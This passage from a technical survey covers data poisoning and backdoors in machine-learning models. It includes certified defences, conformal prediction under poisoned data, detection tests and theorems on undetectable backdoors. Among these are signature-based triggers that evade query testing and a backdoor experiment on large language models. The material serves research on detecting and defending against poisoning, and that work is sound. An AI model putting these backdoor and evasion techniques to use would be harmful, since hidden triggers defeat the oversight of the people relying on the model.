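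### Limiting the complexity of the alternatives

Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, keep the large class of rules but rank them by complexity. A rule that fits the data only by making a strange exception for the test input counts as complex, so an operator can disregard it.

The operator supplies the test input and a budget b. The learner returns a label y and two levels of complexity, c_low and c_high:

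- Some rule of complexity c_low gives the label y and makes at most b errors on the training data.
- No rule with a complexity below c_high gives a different label and makes at most b errors.

The label is correct if the adversary added at most b examples and the true rule has complexity below c_high. The true rule then makes at most b errors, and no rule with complexity below c_high and at most b errors gives a different label. The learner abstains if c_high is no greater than c_low.

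For inputs on a line, complexity can be measured by the number of alternations, which is how many times the label changes from left to right. A threshold has one alternation. In the running example, a rule that labels 15.5 negative with four errors or fewer needs three alternations: to positive near 10.5, to negative just before 15.5 and back to positive just after it. For any b up to 4, the learner therefore returns "positive" with c_low = 1 and c_high = 3. The budget is the same as before, but the true rule can now be anything with fewer than three alternations. At b = 5, a single threshold at 15.7 is enough to label the point negative, so the learner abstains.

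Blum and Saless give a messier example, in which no rule with fewer than seven alternations fits the training data perfectly. These are some of the results for one test point:

| Budget b | Label | Correct if the true rule has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Positive | Fewer than 9 alternations |
| 2 | Positive | Fewer than 5 |
| 4 | Positive | Fewer than 3 |
| 6 | None (abstains) | No guarantee |
| 7 or 8 | Negative | None at all |

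Certifying a prediction as correct under a larger poisoning budget requires assuming a simpler true labeling rule, because more of the apparent complexity in the data could come from poisoned examples. At a budget of 7, the learner even predicts a different label. The operator therefore has to choose the budget and the complexity limit together.

Here the adversary can only add examples, which makes it much harder to force the learner to abstain. Adding examples never reduces the number of errors a wrong rule makes on the training data. In the threshold example, every threshold that calls 15.5 negative still mislabels the five original examples at 11 to 15, whatever the adversary adds. With b set to 4, four additions can't remove the guarantee, whereas three relabelled examples were enough to make the original learner abstain. Adding examples without editing existing ones is also the more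 realistic threat for data from the public web.

### Faster algorithms for particular measures

For alternations, the learner trains once and reuses the results for every test input. During training, it scans the examples from left to right, recording the fewest alternations needed up to each point for every possible number of errors. It then does the same from right to left. For each test input, it tries every way of dividing the b errors between the two sides and joins the best left side to the best right side. This takes time proportional to b, regardless of the size of the training set.

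Blum and Saless also calculate how much clean data is enough. Suppose the true rule has c alternations, and the training and test inputs come from the same distribution. To certify a share 1 − ε of inputs with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

m ≥ 2c × (2(b + 1) + 8 ln(2c/δ)) / ε

examples, provided that enough inputs fall on each side of every alternation. For three alternations, a budget of 250, 95% of inputs and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 66,000 examples. The proof shows that with this much data, at least b + 1 examples will probably fall close to each side of every true alternation. A rule with only b errors can't ignore all of them, so it must change its label in nearly the same places as the true rule.

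Another measure, local margin, works in any number of dimensions and with any number of classes. It defines a rule's complexity as 1 divided by the distance from the test input to the nearest point where the rule's label changes. The calculation needs only the distances from the test input to the training examples. For the test input 15.5 and a poisoning budget of 4, the fifth-closest positive example is 2.5 away. At most four of the five closest positive examples can be poison, so at least one is genuine. If the true label stays the same for more than 2.5 on either side of 15.5, the test input must share that example's positive label.

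This is in effect a nearest-neighbour score with a proof of correctness. It would also defend against the hypothetical attack on deep k-nearest neighbours, in which an adversary planted 75 near-copies of a 7 labelled as 1. With a budget of 75, the copies alone could not certify the label 1, because the learner would need a 76th nearby example with that label. As with other neighbour votes, the distances must come from raw inputs or from features that the adversary can't influence. The operator must also know how far from an input the true label stays constant, which is hard to judge for photographs.

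Global margin instead measures how well a rule separates all of the data, including the test input, after the learner discards up to b examples. With two classes, the learner links every two examples that have different labels and are too close together, then finds the fewest examples it must discard to break all the links. Efficient matching algorithms solve this problem and can update the answer for a new test input without starting again. Blum and Saless prove that the problem is NP-hard with three or more classes, so probably no algorithm is fast on every dataset.

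The paper acknowledges that its guarantees generally take a great deal of computation. For an arbitrary measure of complexity, the learner has to solve a new optimisation problem for each test input, much as the original learner had to retrain. The paper's fast algorithms cover a few simple measures and don't extend to the rules that a neural network learns.

The complexity limit is also an assumption that the training data can't confirm. In the earlier example with a real exception between 15.2 and 15.8, the true rule has three alternations. The learner returns c_high = 3 for 15.5, so its guarantee correctly excludes this case, but an operator who considers three alternations unnatural would accept the wrong label. Rare but legitimate cases, such as patients with an unusual combination of symptoms, are the most likely to look like unnatural exceptions.

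The original guarantee holds for every input, including one that an adversary has altered, but the alteration may push the input into a region where the learner abstains. Balcan and colleagues left open how often an adversary could do this. According to Blum and Saless, a 2023 paper by Balcan, Hanneke, Pukdee and Sharma extended the model to address test-time attacks.

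## Prediction sets when training or calibration data is poisoned

Vote margins and robustly-reliable learners each certify a single label. Split conformal prediction instead outputs a set of labels and guarantees coverage, meaning that the set contains the true label with a stated probability, such as 90%. The method uses calibration data to choose the threshold for including a label, and poisoning this data does different damage from poisoning the training data.

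If an adversary poisons only the training data, average coverage still holds, because the guarantee applies even to a bad model. But the sets can become too large to be useful. Suppose the target coverage is 90% and poisoning makes the scores of a ten-class model unrelated to the labels. Each label then passes the threshold nine times in ten, so the average set contains nine of the ten labels. The adversary can also change the set for one chosen input without violating the guarantee, because 90% coverage allows one set in ten to miss the true label.

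All this assumes that the calibration examples are clean and exchangeable with the new inputs. If no calibration photograph contains a yellow square, a backdoored model can return only "fox" for every cat with a yellow square while coverage on ordinary photographs stays at 90%. Scholten and Günnemann add that an adversary who knows the calibration set could make the model behave differently on it than on new data. For example, the adversary might slip copies of the calibration images into the training set. The model would memorise them and score them too highly, making the threshold too strict for everything else.

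### Changing the sets of chosen inputs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, tested how well poisoned training data can change the prediction sets for chosen inputs. Their adversary either shrinks the sets, so that doubtful cases look certain, or enlarges them. The adversary also tries to keep the predicted label unchanged and the true label in the set, so that accuracy and coverage barely change. Their example is a doctor who uses the sets to decide which of a model's diagnoses need a closer look.

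In the main setting, the adversary does not know the victim's model or its training examples, but trains a stand-in model on similar data. The adversary changes each pixel of the poisoned images by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and these images make up between 0.5% and 8% of the training set.

On CIFAR-10, with 90% coverage and softmax probability as the score, the prediction sets for the chosen images had 2.0 labels on average before poisoning. Poisoning 2% of the training data, or roughly 1,000 images, shrank these sets by 46% to 48%, to barely more than one label. Poisoning 0.5% shrank them by 36% to 38%. The poisoned model mostly predicted the same labels as the clean one and had similar coverage.

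Random noise in the same share of images also shrank the sets, though by less than 32%. The sets may have shrunk because the chosen images were unusual to begin with. A typical CIFAR-10 set at this coverage has about one label, so retraining a model for any reason would tend to shrink some of the two-label sets. The attack itself may therefore account for only part of the 32% reduction.

Existing defences weakened the attack but none stopped it, so Li and colleagues' description of them as ineffective is too strong. With the softmax score and a 2% budget, three defences lowered the reduction from 46% to between 34% and 39%. With a score designed to resist test-time attacks, the best of them lowered it from 49% to 24%.

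### How poisoned calibration scores move the threshold

Poisoning the calibration data directly undermines coverage. The effect is easiest to calculate with scores that are higher when a label fits better, the reverse of nonconformity scores. The prediction set includes every label whose score is at least the threshold. With n calibration examples and a target coverage of 90%, the threshold is the k-th lowest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)/10, rounded down.

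With 1,000 clean scores, the threshold is the 100th lowest. The score of a new example's true label falls below it with probability 100/1,001, so coverage is 90%. If an adversary changes 20 of the lowest scores to very high ones, the threshold becomes the score that was originally the 120th lowest, and coverage drops to 1 − 120/1,001, or 88%.

| Change to the calibration data | Scores in total | Threshold, as a rank among the original scores | Coverage |
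|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100th lowest | 90.0% |
| 20 low scores altered to very high | 1,000 | 120th lowest | 88.0% |
| 20 lowest scores deleted | 980 | 118th lowest | 88.2% |
| 20 very high scores inserted | 1,020 | 102nd lowest | 89.8% |
| 20 very low scores inserted | 1,020 | 82nd lowest | 91.8% |
| 111 very low scores inserted | 1,111 | Below all of them | 100% |

An adversary who can only add examples can hardly lower coverage, since reducing it to 50% would take 4,000 very high scores. Enlarging the prediction sets is much easier, because mislabelled examples usually get low scores and anyone who contributes data can supply them. Adding 20 mislabelled examples lowers the threshold, which raises coverage to about 92% but also lets in more wrong labels. Adding 111 makes the threshold itself a poisoned score, and every set contains every label. Coverage is then 100%, so an operator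 who monitors only coverage would see no problem.

Small shifts in coverage are also hard to notice. Even with clean data, coverage varies between sets of 1,000 calibration examples with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a drop from 90% to 88% is only about two standard deviations.

Poisoned calibration data shifts the threshold applied to every input, so it changes the prediction set of any input that has a label scoring close to that threshold. Unlike poisoned training data, it can't target a single input.

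### Protecting average coverage

The simplest protection is a safety margin. An operator who expects up to 20 altered scores can use the 80th lowest score as the threshold instead of the 100th. No matter how the adversary alters those 20 scores, the 80th lowest is never higher than the original 100th, so coverage stays at 90% or more. The lower threshold raises nominal coverage to 92% and makes the sets slightly larger when there is no attack.

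A smaller margin is enough if examples are poisoned at random. In Huber contamination, a standard statistical model, each example comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − δ and from a distribution of the adversary's choice with probability δ. The adversary can't choose which clean examples to replace. In *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) attribute a simple correction to Barber and colleagues (2023). To keep the miss rate on clean data at α, the operator aims for α(1 − δ). With 2% contamination, the target for a 10% miss rate on clean data is 9.8%.

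Ordinary label mistakes usually make prediction sets larger than necessary without making them miss more true labels. Einbinder and colleagues studied random label noise in the calibration data. In the threshold calculation, for example, if 5% of the calibration labels are wrong and these examples get the lowest scores, coverage rises to 1 − (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 94.7%. An adversary who wants to lower coverage has to make hard examples look easy, which random errors rarely do.

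Zhang and colleagues studied the cost of contamination in regression, where the model predicts a number and the prediction set is an interval around it. The threshold is now an error size, and the interval extends that far on either side of the prediction. With a share δ of the calibration data contaminated, they prove that the threshold in the underlying distribution moves by at most

δ(1 − α) / ((1 − δ) × r₀)

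where r₀ is the lowest density of the clean errors near the threshold. Suppose a model predicts house prices, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.02. If at least 1% of clean errors fall in every $1,000 band near the threshold, the threshold moves by at most 0.018/0.0098 = 1.84 thousand dollars. The interval is then at most about $3,700 longer or shorter. The bound holds however extreme the poison is, but only while δ is below α. Above that, as with the 111 inserted scores, the poison can set the threshold itself.

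For contaminated training data, they assume that replacing k of n examples changes every prediction by at most L × k/n, for some constant L. They derive L for a regularised linear model. For neural networks, L would have to be too large to be useful, because targeted poisoning can change a network's answer to one input with a few dozen examples out of tens of thousands.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) protects coverage against a more specific threat, an adversary who makes limited changes to the features or labels of existing examples. The method calculates how much the adversary could have changed each score and builds prediction sets that allow for the worst case. Scholten and Günnemann note that it doesn't cover inserted or deleted examples.

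Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, consider calibration data spread over many clients, such as hospitals that can't share patient records, where some clients are malicious and may report anything. They prove a bound on their method's coverage that comes close to the target as the amount of data grows. They also estimate the number of malicious clients when the operator doesn't know it.

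In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) deliberately perturb the calibration inputs as a defence against test-time attacks. They found that coverage changes steadily in one direction as the perturbation gets stronger, so an operator can choose a strength that keeps coverage near the target. The method assumes that the operator starts with clean calibration data.

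### Protecting each prediction set

An adversary can change the prediction set for one patient even when average coverage holds. Scholten and Günnemann therefore designed reliable prediction sets, which come with a certificate for each input. They call a set coverage reliable if no adversary within the budget can remove a label from it, size reliable if none can add one, and robust if both hold.

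The adversary may insert, delete or relabel up to r_t training examples and up to r_c calibration examples. As with vote margins, an altered image counts as two changes, but a flipped label counts as one because the hash depends only on the image.

Against training poison, they use a vote-based score. As in deep partition aggregation, the developer trains k_t models on separate parts of the data. If π_y is the share of models that vote for label y, the score of y is

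s(x, y) = exp(π_y) / Σ over labels j of exp(π_j)

Suppose 100 models sort photographs into ten classes, and 60 vote for "cat", 30 for "fox" and 10 for "dog". These labels score 0.162, 0.120 and 0.098, and the other seven score 0.089 each. With a threshold of 0.108, the prediction set contains "cat" and "fox".

Scholten and Günnemann apply a softmax to the vote shares because they found that raw shares gave overly large sets. Ties probably explain part of this. If the models are weak, many true labels in the calibration data get no votes, and the threshold may fall to zero, which admits every label. With the softmax, a label with no votes scores lower when the votes are concentrated on one label, so the threshold can still exclude it.

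Each poisoned training example changes at most one model, so r_t of them change at most r_t votes. In the example, four poisoned images could at worst move four votes from "fox" to "cat", which lowers the score of "fox" to 0.115, or four votes from "cat" to "dog", which raises the score of "dog" to 0.102. The same models score the calibration examples, so the threshold can also move, say to anywhere between 0.104 and 0.112. Even in the worst case, "fox" stays in the set and "dog" stays out, so the set is robust against four poisoned images.

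This bound is cautious because it covers the case where the poison pushes every calibration score in the most damaging direction and the test input's score in the opposite direction. A single set of four images could probably not do all of that at once.

The operator defends against poisoned calibration data by using a hash to split the calibration set into k_c parts and computing a separate threshold from each, which gives k_c prediction sets for every input. The final set contains the labels that appear in enough of these sets, with the required number set by a binomial distribution. If each of 22 sets contained the true label independently with probability 90%, the true label would appear in at least 18 of them more than 90% of the time, but in at least 19 only about 83% of the time. A label must therefore appear in at least 18 sets when there are 22 parts, and in at least 34 when there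 are 40.

One poisoned calibration example changes one part of the calibration data, and so at most one of the 22 prediction sets. A label that appears in all 22 stays in the final set if it loses four appearances, but not if it loses five. A label that appears in none needs 18 poisoned examples to enter the final set, so removing labels is much easier than adding them.

When both training and calibration data may be poisoned, the operator first counts the sets that are certain to contain a label despite r_t poisoned training examples, then subtracts r_c, the number of poisoned calibration examples. If 38 of 40 sets are certain to contain "cat", poisoning four calibration examples cannot remove the label, because the remaining 34 sets are enough to keep it.

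Scholten and Günnemann tested this on CIFAR-10 at a target coverage of 90%, with 1,000 images for calibration and 9,000 for testing.

| Where the poison may be | Parts | Coverage without poison | Mean set size | Sets certain to keep all their labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration data | 22 calibration | 90.2% | 0.94 | Over 93% with 4 poisoned examples |
| Training data | 100 training | 90.7% | 3.18 | Over 34% with 4 |
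| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | Over 31% with 3 of each |

The calibration result is strong, although four poisoned examples is the most that 22 parts can withstand. The figure includes some empty sets, which cannot lose labels. At least 6% of the sets must be empty, since the mean size is 0.94. The guarantee against added labels holds under much heavier poisoning, covering over 87% of the sets with 15 poisoned examples.

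With protection against training-data poisoning, prediction sets are more than three times as large, and most of them have no guarantee against four poisoned images out of 50,000. Deep partition aggregation could certify half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine insertions, but its guarantee only had to cover the winning label. A guarantee for a prediction set must also cover the lowest-scoring label in the set, and poisoning also changes the threshold for including labels.

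An operator whose data may already be poisoned has to interpret the certificates as limits on how the prediction set would change if the poisoning were undone. Size reliability then means that undoing it would not add a label, so the adversary hasn't removed one. Coverage reliability means that undoing it would not remove a label, so the adversary hasn't added one. This is helpful for calibration poisoning, because size reliability is the stronger guarantee there and a missing label is usually the more dangerous error.

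When the calibration data is split, each part needs at least nine examples to exclude any label at 90% coverage, because with fewer the lowest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), is above 0.1. Forty parts therefore need at least 360 examples. In practice they need more, because the hash doesn't divide the examples evenly and the smallest part must still have nine after r_c deletions.

The proof that majority sets keep 90% coverage on clean data also has a gap, because it treats the 40 sets as independent on the grounds that they use separate calibration examples. All 40 are built for the same new input, and if that input is unusual, many of them are likely to miss its true label together. Suppose each part has exactly nine examples, so that its threshold is the lowest of nine scores. A true label whose score is lower than 81% of clean scores falls below all nine with probability 0.81⁹, or 15%. It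 is then missing from six of the 40 sets on average, the most that the rule allows. True labels with lower scores are usually left out of the majority set, so coverage is about 82% instead of 90%.

The shortfall shrinks as the parts grow, because their thresholds become more alike. In the experiments, coverage was close to or above 90%, perhaps helped by cautious rounding of the thresholds. An operator using small parts should measure coverage on clean data before relying on the theorem. The certificates for individual sets don't depend on this step of the proof.

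With more classes, the main limit is again the accuracy lost by splitting the training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, dividing the training set into ten parts reduced each model's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average set had over 42 labels. Starting from models pretrained on a larger image collection reduced the average to about 18 labels, even with 100 parts, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Splitting only the calibration data gave much smaller sets, with fewer than four labels per set for up to 26 parts.

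Zhang and colleagues describe a newer method of this kind, EnCP (Yang and colleagues, 2026), which also splits the data and takes a vote to withstand a limited number of poisoned training or calibration examples.

### Comparing sets from clean and suspect data

Prediction sets can also reveal poison. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (January 2025) proposes the Conformal Separability Test, which compares the sets that a clean dataset and a suspect one produce for the same input:

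1. The defender computes each label's p-value from the clean dataset and again from the suspect one, using a model trained on each.
2. For each label, the defender keeps the smaller of the two p-values.
3. If the largest of these is at or below a threshold ε, no label belongs to both prediction sets, and the defender flags the input.

Take a photograph of a cat with a yellow square, and suppose the suspect data contains the backdoor.

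| Label | p-value from clean data | p-value from suspect data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Fox | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

At ε = 0.05, the clean set contains "cat" and "dog", and the suspect set contains only "fox". They don't overlap, so the test flags the photograph.

The theorem states that the test can detect any effective trigger attack, even from an adversary with unlimited computing power. This follows almost directly from the paper's definition of "effective". To be effective at a level r, an attack must raise the target label's p-value from below r to above it and leave every other label's p-value at or below r. The suspect set then contains only the target label, which the clean set doesn't contain, so the two sets can't overlap.

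The other part of the argument is that the two sets rarely fail to overlap without poison. If both datasets are clean, each set misses the true label with probability at most ε, so both contain it, and therefore overlap, with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The paper gives a slightly higher bound, (1 − ε)², by assuming that the two comparisons are independent. They can't be, because they share the test input, but at ε = 0.05 correcting this only raises the limit on false alarms from 9.75% to 10%.

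An adversary can make the model predict the wrong label without meeting the definition. Suppose the poison gives "fox" a p-value of 0.40 and leaves "cat" at 0.10. The model predicts "fox", but "cat" is in both prediction sets, so the test doesn't flag the photograph. The paper calls such an attack only "weakly effective", though a user who sees just the predicted label gets the same wrong answer. The formal model also covers only adversaries who alter existing examples, not those who add new ones.

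The experiments used small patches as triggers on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, with 500 triggered and 500 clean test images for each. These are some of the results at ε = 0.05:

| Image set | Share poisoned | Trigger success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
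| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The listed shares understate the amount of poison, because the patch was added to a new random sample of images in every pass over the training data. A share of 0.002% means one CIFAR-10 image per pass, or about 200 over all of training. Detection improves as the trigger becomes more reliable, because when the trigger fails, the prediction doesn't change and there is little for the test to detect.

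The test also did well against Witches' Brew, a triggerless attack that slightly perturbs training images to change the prediction on one unmodified target image. In 100 trials with 1.1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 35% of the time. At ε = 0.15, the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

In the patch experiments, though, the clean dataset was the original version of the poisoned one. A defender who had both could find altered images by comparing the files. In practice, the defender is more likely to have a smaller trusted dataset. A model trained on it would be less accurate and give larger prediction sets, which are more likely to contain the adversary's label as well as the true one. The two prediction sets would then overlap more often, and the test would miss more attacks.

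## What no score can detect

The certificates for votes, single labels and prediction sets assume a limited number of poisoned examples and a defender who does the training. Without those assumptions, some backdoors provably escape every practical test. Other impossibility theorems apply even when the adversary can only change data. Each theorem covers a particular adversary and kind of test, so none proves that every score must fail.

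### Backdoors built on digital signatures

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly plans to charge applicants for advice on how to change a few digits of their applications so that the model approves them.

Its backdoor can use a digital signature, a number that proves who wrote a message. The writer computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The company adds a signature checker to the finished model, which then works like this:

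1. The model treats part of each input, such as the last digits of the loan amount and other numbers, as a possible signature of the rest.
2. If the signature is invalid, the original classifier decides. Ordinary applications have practically no chance of containing a valid one.
3. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier and returns whatever label the company wants.

Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The backdoor is therefore undetectable with query access, meaning no efficient test can tell the two models apart by submitting inputs and reading outputs. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester who can read the model's parameters might notice the signature checker, but still couldn't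 produce an input that activates it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that are undetectable even to a tester who has all of the parameters and the training data. These work for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers that define the features with numbers containing a hidden pattern. For one of the networks, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The trigger is the same secret vector added to every input, so it is easier to copy than a signature.

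*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that are undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. It also describes a 2024 extension of full-access backdoors to a class of neural networks and language models. That extension uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two with the same behaviour look alike, and it is still far too inefficient for practical use.

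These results show that tests run before the model goes into use cannot detect the backdoor. An auditor who measured the calibration of the bank's model would get the same figures with and without the signature checker, because the reference set would contain no signed applications.

Goldwasser and colleagues' results on undetectable backdoors don't apply directly to support scores under data poisoning, because they assume an adversary who controls the training process, or at least its random numbers. The researchers also suspected that a backdoor planted by poisoning the data would probably be detectable, because existing defences can find statistical traces of it.

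The other is that the tester never sees a triggered input, whereas a support score is computed for the very input that someone has submitted. An operator who received a signed application and could read the model's parameters could see the checker accept the signature. Even with query access, changing one digit would usually break the signature and restore the original decision. STRIP and SCALE-UP would probably miss this, because they flag predictions that are too stable and this one is unusually fragile. (An adversary could also use error-correcting codes to make the trigger survive small changes.)

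Softmax confidence offers no protection, since the checker can output any confidence the company likes. A vote among models that the bank trained itself would be unaffected, because the company's model has no part in it.

### A game with one suspicious input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who does see the suspicious input. They define a game in which the attacker knows the defender's method in advance:

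1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier from some fixed class.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored classifier from the same class. It must give the trigger a different label, but may disagree with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original classifier with a random input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger.
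5. The defender must accept the original and reject the backdoored one.

The defender can read the classifier's full description and draw more inputs, but the suspect classifier supplies their labels. This game is the closest theoretical match to flagging inputs one at a time, because the defender has a model and a single input and must accept or reject the prediction. The attacker is stronger than one who can only poison data, since the game allows any change to the model that stays within ε.

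The attacker's main handicap is having to choose the original classifier before anyone knows the random trigger. Suppose each classifier in the class labels exactly one input positive. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an original that labels it positive and a backdoored classifier that labels some other random input positive. In both cases, the defender would see a classifier with one randomly placed positive input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess whether the classifier was backdoored.

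How well the defender can do depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of thresholds on a line has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. More flexible classes have higher VC dimensions.

With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning is

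1 − (a constant factor) × VC dimension × ε

or one half, from guessing, if that is larger. The defender draws many small samples, labels them with the suspect classifier, learns a new classifier from each, and takes a vote on the suspicious input. If the vote disagrees with the suspect classifier, the defender rejects. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that at least four in five samples contain none of the inputs the attacker changed. The new classifiers then mostly reproduce the original's behaviour without the backdoor.

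With the constants in the proof, the bound on the defender's chance of losing is roughly 15 × VC dimension × ε. For a VC dimension of 10 and a backdoor that changes one input in 100,000, this is 0.15%. For a VC dimension of 10,000, it is above 1, so there is no guarantee. No method could remove the dependence on VC dimension. If there are only d inputs and the class can label them in every possible way, changing one label gives another classifier in the class, and the defender has no way to tell that it was changed.

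### Efficient defenders

The general method takes exponential time, but it becomes efficient if the class can be learned efficiently. For the class of all polynomial-size programs, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

In the proof, the attacker starts with a program that uses a secret key to give every input a fixed label that looks random. The attacker then "punctures" the key at the trigger. The punctured key still gives every other input its original label, but reveals nothing about the trigger's. The attacker writes the opposite label for the trigger into the program and scrambles the whole program with obfuscation. The defender can't read the program, and the trigger's new label looks as random as all the others.

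This result shows that no efficient score computed from the model and one input works for every possible model. That includes softmax confidence, stability under perturbation and distances between activations. Such a score could still work for the models people train in practice, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce a punctured key. Christiano and colleagues think that a trained network could be obfuscated in the looser sense that people find it hard to understand.

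They also note that a defender with the original key could easily identify the trigger. Victims of data poisoning usually have something comparable, because they can inspect the training data and retrain without parts of it.

Decision trees have an efficient defence if every input is equally likely. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. The defender counts the tests applied to the suspicious input and rejects it if there are too many. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20, meaning after 20 tests, with probability 1/2²⁰, so it reaches some leaf at depth 20 or more less than 0.1% of the time. If the backdoor changes at most one input in 2⁴⁰, the trigger's depths in the original and backdoored trees must add up to at least 40. The trigger is random, so its depth is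 almost always below 20 in the original tree and therefore above 20 in the backdoored one. A limit of 20 thus falsely rejects less than 0.1% of random inputs and misses less than 0.1% of triggers.

This check examines how the classifier reached its answer and doesn't need to learn anything. Anomaly detection on activations tries to do something similar for neural networks, but it can fail, as an example from Thomas Read shows. He found two logical formulas that disagree on only one input, the backdoor trigger. On random inputs, every component of the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A detector that looked for rare signals at single components would therefore miss the trigger, although rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a very rare signal.

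### Why poisoned labels can't hide a cryptographic trigger

An attacker who can only supply labelled examples can't plant a trigger rule with the protection of a digital signature. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on a certain number of labelled examples produces a model that reliably reacts to triggered inputs and to nothing else, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of inputs, each marked as triggered or not, can run the same procedure to get an equally good detector. Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, poisoned labels can't plant it.

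Kaneko tested two rules based on secret keys in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For one rule, the key was a single secret position, and the attack and the defender's reconstruction both improved with more examples. For the other, both stayed at chance because recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem requires the defender to have marked examples of triggered inputs, which might come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from an investigation after an attack. An operator judging the first triggered request has none, so the theorem does not provide a support score. Kaneko also excludes attacks in which the poisoned inputs, and not just their labels, carry information about the secret rule, as they do in many attacks with correctly labelled poison.

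### How few correctly labelled changes are enough

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that an adversary can make a chosen prediction fail without using any wrong labels. Suppose a learner trains on m randomly drawn examples and, without an attack, has a probability ε of mislabelling a particular input. The probability is over the draw of the training set. By replacing at most

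√(−ln(ε × γ) × m)

examples with other correctly labelled ones, an adversary can raise the probability of failure to at least 1 − γ. These are some values for a final failure probability of 99%:

| Training examples | Failure probability before the attack | Replacements | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 303 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 429 | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,035 | 0.30% |
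| 100,000,000 | 1% | 30,349 | 0.03% |

The number of replacements grows with the square root of the training set's size, so their share shrinks as the set grows. This number is an upper limit on what the adversary needs, and a particular learner may fail with far fewer.

The attack works because random training sets are closer to each other than they seem. Suppose half of all photographs are taken outdoors, and a learner mislabels some input whenever more than 5,116 of its 10,000 training photographs are outdoor ones. A random training set has that many about 1% of the time. But 99% of training sets have at least 4,884 outdoor photographs, so replacing 233 indoor photographs with correctly labelled outdoor ones is almost always enough to cause the mistake. A mathematical principle called concentration of measure ensures that something similar holds for any set of "bad" training sets that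 isn't too improbable, however complicated the reason they are bad.

The theorem assumes a powerful adversary who sees the whole training set before choosing replacements and can edit any part of it. It also assumes a deterministic learner, which always produces the same model from the same data. It proves only that suitable replacements exist, and finding them might take an impractical amount of computation.

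Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the "failure" can be any bad event that depends on the trained model. For example, the wrong label might get a credibility above 0.9 or win a vote by more than 50. If such a failure happens for 1% of clean training sets of 10,000 examples, the adversary can make it happen for 99% by replacing 303 examples. The result therefore covers every score that depends deterministically on the training data, but only for inputs on which the score sometimes fails by chance.

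This is compatible with the certificates for bounded budgets. If a correct prediction withstands 500 replacements in at least half of all training sets of 10,000 examples, the same mathematics implies that its failure probability without an attack is below one in 30 billion. So predictions can be this secure only for inputs that the learner almost never gets wrong.

### The best achievable error

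*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) examines how well any learner can do when the adversary knows the test input and replaces a share η of the training data with arbitrary examples. The paper assumes that some rule in a class of VC dimension d labels everything correctly, and it puts no limit on the learner's computing power. It measures error as the probability that the adversary can make the learner mislabel a random test input.

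On the worst distribution for the class, the lowest achievable error is proportional to η × d. The proofs place it between ηd/32 (or 1%, if that is smaller) and 42ηd. For a VC dimension of 10 and 0.1% poisoned data, the range is from 0.03% to 42%, which is too wide to predict an actual error rate. Hanneke and colleagues list the gap between the constants as an open problem. The theorem does show how the error grows, since doubling either the poisoned fraction or the VC dimension doubles both bounds until they reach their limits.

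The proof of the lower bound also shows why no score can solve the problem. Suppose there are only ten possible inputs, and the class contains every possible labeling of them. Nine of the inputs are rare, each making up 0.05% of the data, so each appears about 50 times in a training set of 100,000. An adversary who can replace 100 examples can relabel every copy of the rare input under test.

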